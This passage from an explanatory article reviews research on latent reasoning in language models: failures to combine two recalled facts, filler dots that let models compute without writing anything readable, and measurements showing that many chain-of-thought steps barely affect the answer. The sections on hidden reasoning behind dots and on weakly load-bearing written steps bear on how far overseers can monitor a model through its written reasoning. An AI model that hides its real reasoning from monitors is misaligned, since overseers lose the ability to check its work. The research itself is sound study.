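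The models succeeded when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt, and often when only one of the facts was new. For example, a model trained on the fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could name the creator of Kevin's favourite language, because it had already learned a great deal about Python. Balesni and colleagues therefore warn against treating the failure as a fundamental limit. Facts from fine-tuning may be harder to combine than facts that appeared in many contexts, much as the reversal curse is worst for facts learned in only one order.

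Models can also fail when the facts are well known. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes research in which models often retrieved the linking fact correctly but did not use it in their later layers. In an experiment by Biran and colleagues, copying activations from a late layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. This suggests that the model often had the right link but too few layers left to use it. A fixed serial depth would produce this kind of failure, and writing the link down avoids it.

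### What a row of dots can do

If written steps help only because of their content, meaningless text should not help. In 2023, researchers replaced chains of thought with dots, and the dots did not help. More recent models do benefit from such *filler tokens*.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, placed filler between a question and its answer, either dots or a run of numbers or letters in order. A typical question required adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6). The table shows accuracy without and with filler, in most cases for the filler length or type that helped most.

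| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a recalled fact | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a particular letter of a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Both models had difficulty adding two recalled facts, even with filler. Brauer and colleagues looked inside the models at the filler positions and could usually read both facts there. When the answer was right, the sum also appeared in the late layers, just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, both facts were still present but the sum was missing, so the models had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

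To check that the models used this information, the researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the stored activations at the filler positions from the first question into the model's run on the second. The answer to the first question rose from about 96th place to 11th among the model's predictions for the second, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. Copying only the positions where a particular fact was readable produced most of the effect.

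This is clear evidence of hidden reasoning, because the text contains only dots. The researchers could still recover most of the intermediate values from the activations, with 82% to 94% accuracy when another model helped interpret the readings. That is encouraging for interpretability tools, though the intermediate results in these tasks are simple enough to name with a single word or number.

Filler does not increase the number of steps a model can perform in sequence. The dots are the same for every question, so they can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first, as a written word can. They do give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. The large gain on chains of equations probably means that the model already had enough layers to solve those chains, and the extra positions helped it use those layers more reliably.

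The benefit of filler varies between models. In tests by Baherwani and colleagues, counting from 1 to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on nested arithmetic from 46% to 57%, but several open models did not improve on that task. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, mostly in smaller models. Some of the benefit may not come from reasoning. In one test with Qwen3-235B, filler still helped when the researchers prevented its positions from attending to the question. Baherwani and colleagues also found that the gains were small compared with those from a real chain of thought.

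### Do the written steps carry the reasoning?

Since models can do useful work behind meaningless text, they might also do it behind text that looks like reasoning. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each written step affects a model's answer. (Theirs is the work behind the figure of 30% to 60% that Quanta Magazine reported.) They slightly changed the numbers in one step, had the model answer immediately, and recorded how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

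$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{changed}}|\right)$$

Suppose altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 95% to 93% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 60% to 20% when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.40) / 2, or 0.21. The second measurement matters because a model may do without a step only because the earlier steps already contain the same information.

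Most steps scored very low. When a model with 7 billion parameters worked on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, its steps averaged about 0.03, and only 2.3% scored above 0.7. On MATH, an easier set of problems, about 35% of the steps written by the much larger Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B.

A low-scoring step may repeat something or check a result that was already right, as steps written by people sometimes do, so a low score does not show that the real reasoning happened elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues found that a model kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. This suggests that a good deal of the chain of thought was padding, but that the model relied on some of the written steps.

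How much a model needs written steps depends on the difficulty of the problem. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cut off a model's chain of thought at different points and asked for the answer. On grade-school mathematics in English, their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, answered about a fifth of the problems correctly before writing anything. When cut off partway through its reasoning, it often gave the right answer before that answer had appeared in its text.

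The score combining these results is high when a model is often right before it has written the answer down. The same model scored 0.53 on the grade-school problems and 0.06 on AIME problems. Even the higher score overstates what the model did without text, because halfway through a solution it could use the intermediate results it had already written. The models tested are much weaker than GPT-5.5, which might answer more of the AIME problems immediately. But on problems that were hard for the tested models, they rarely had the right answer until they had written out most of the working.
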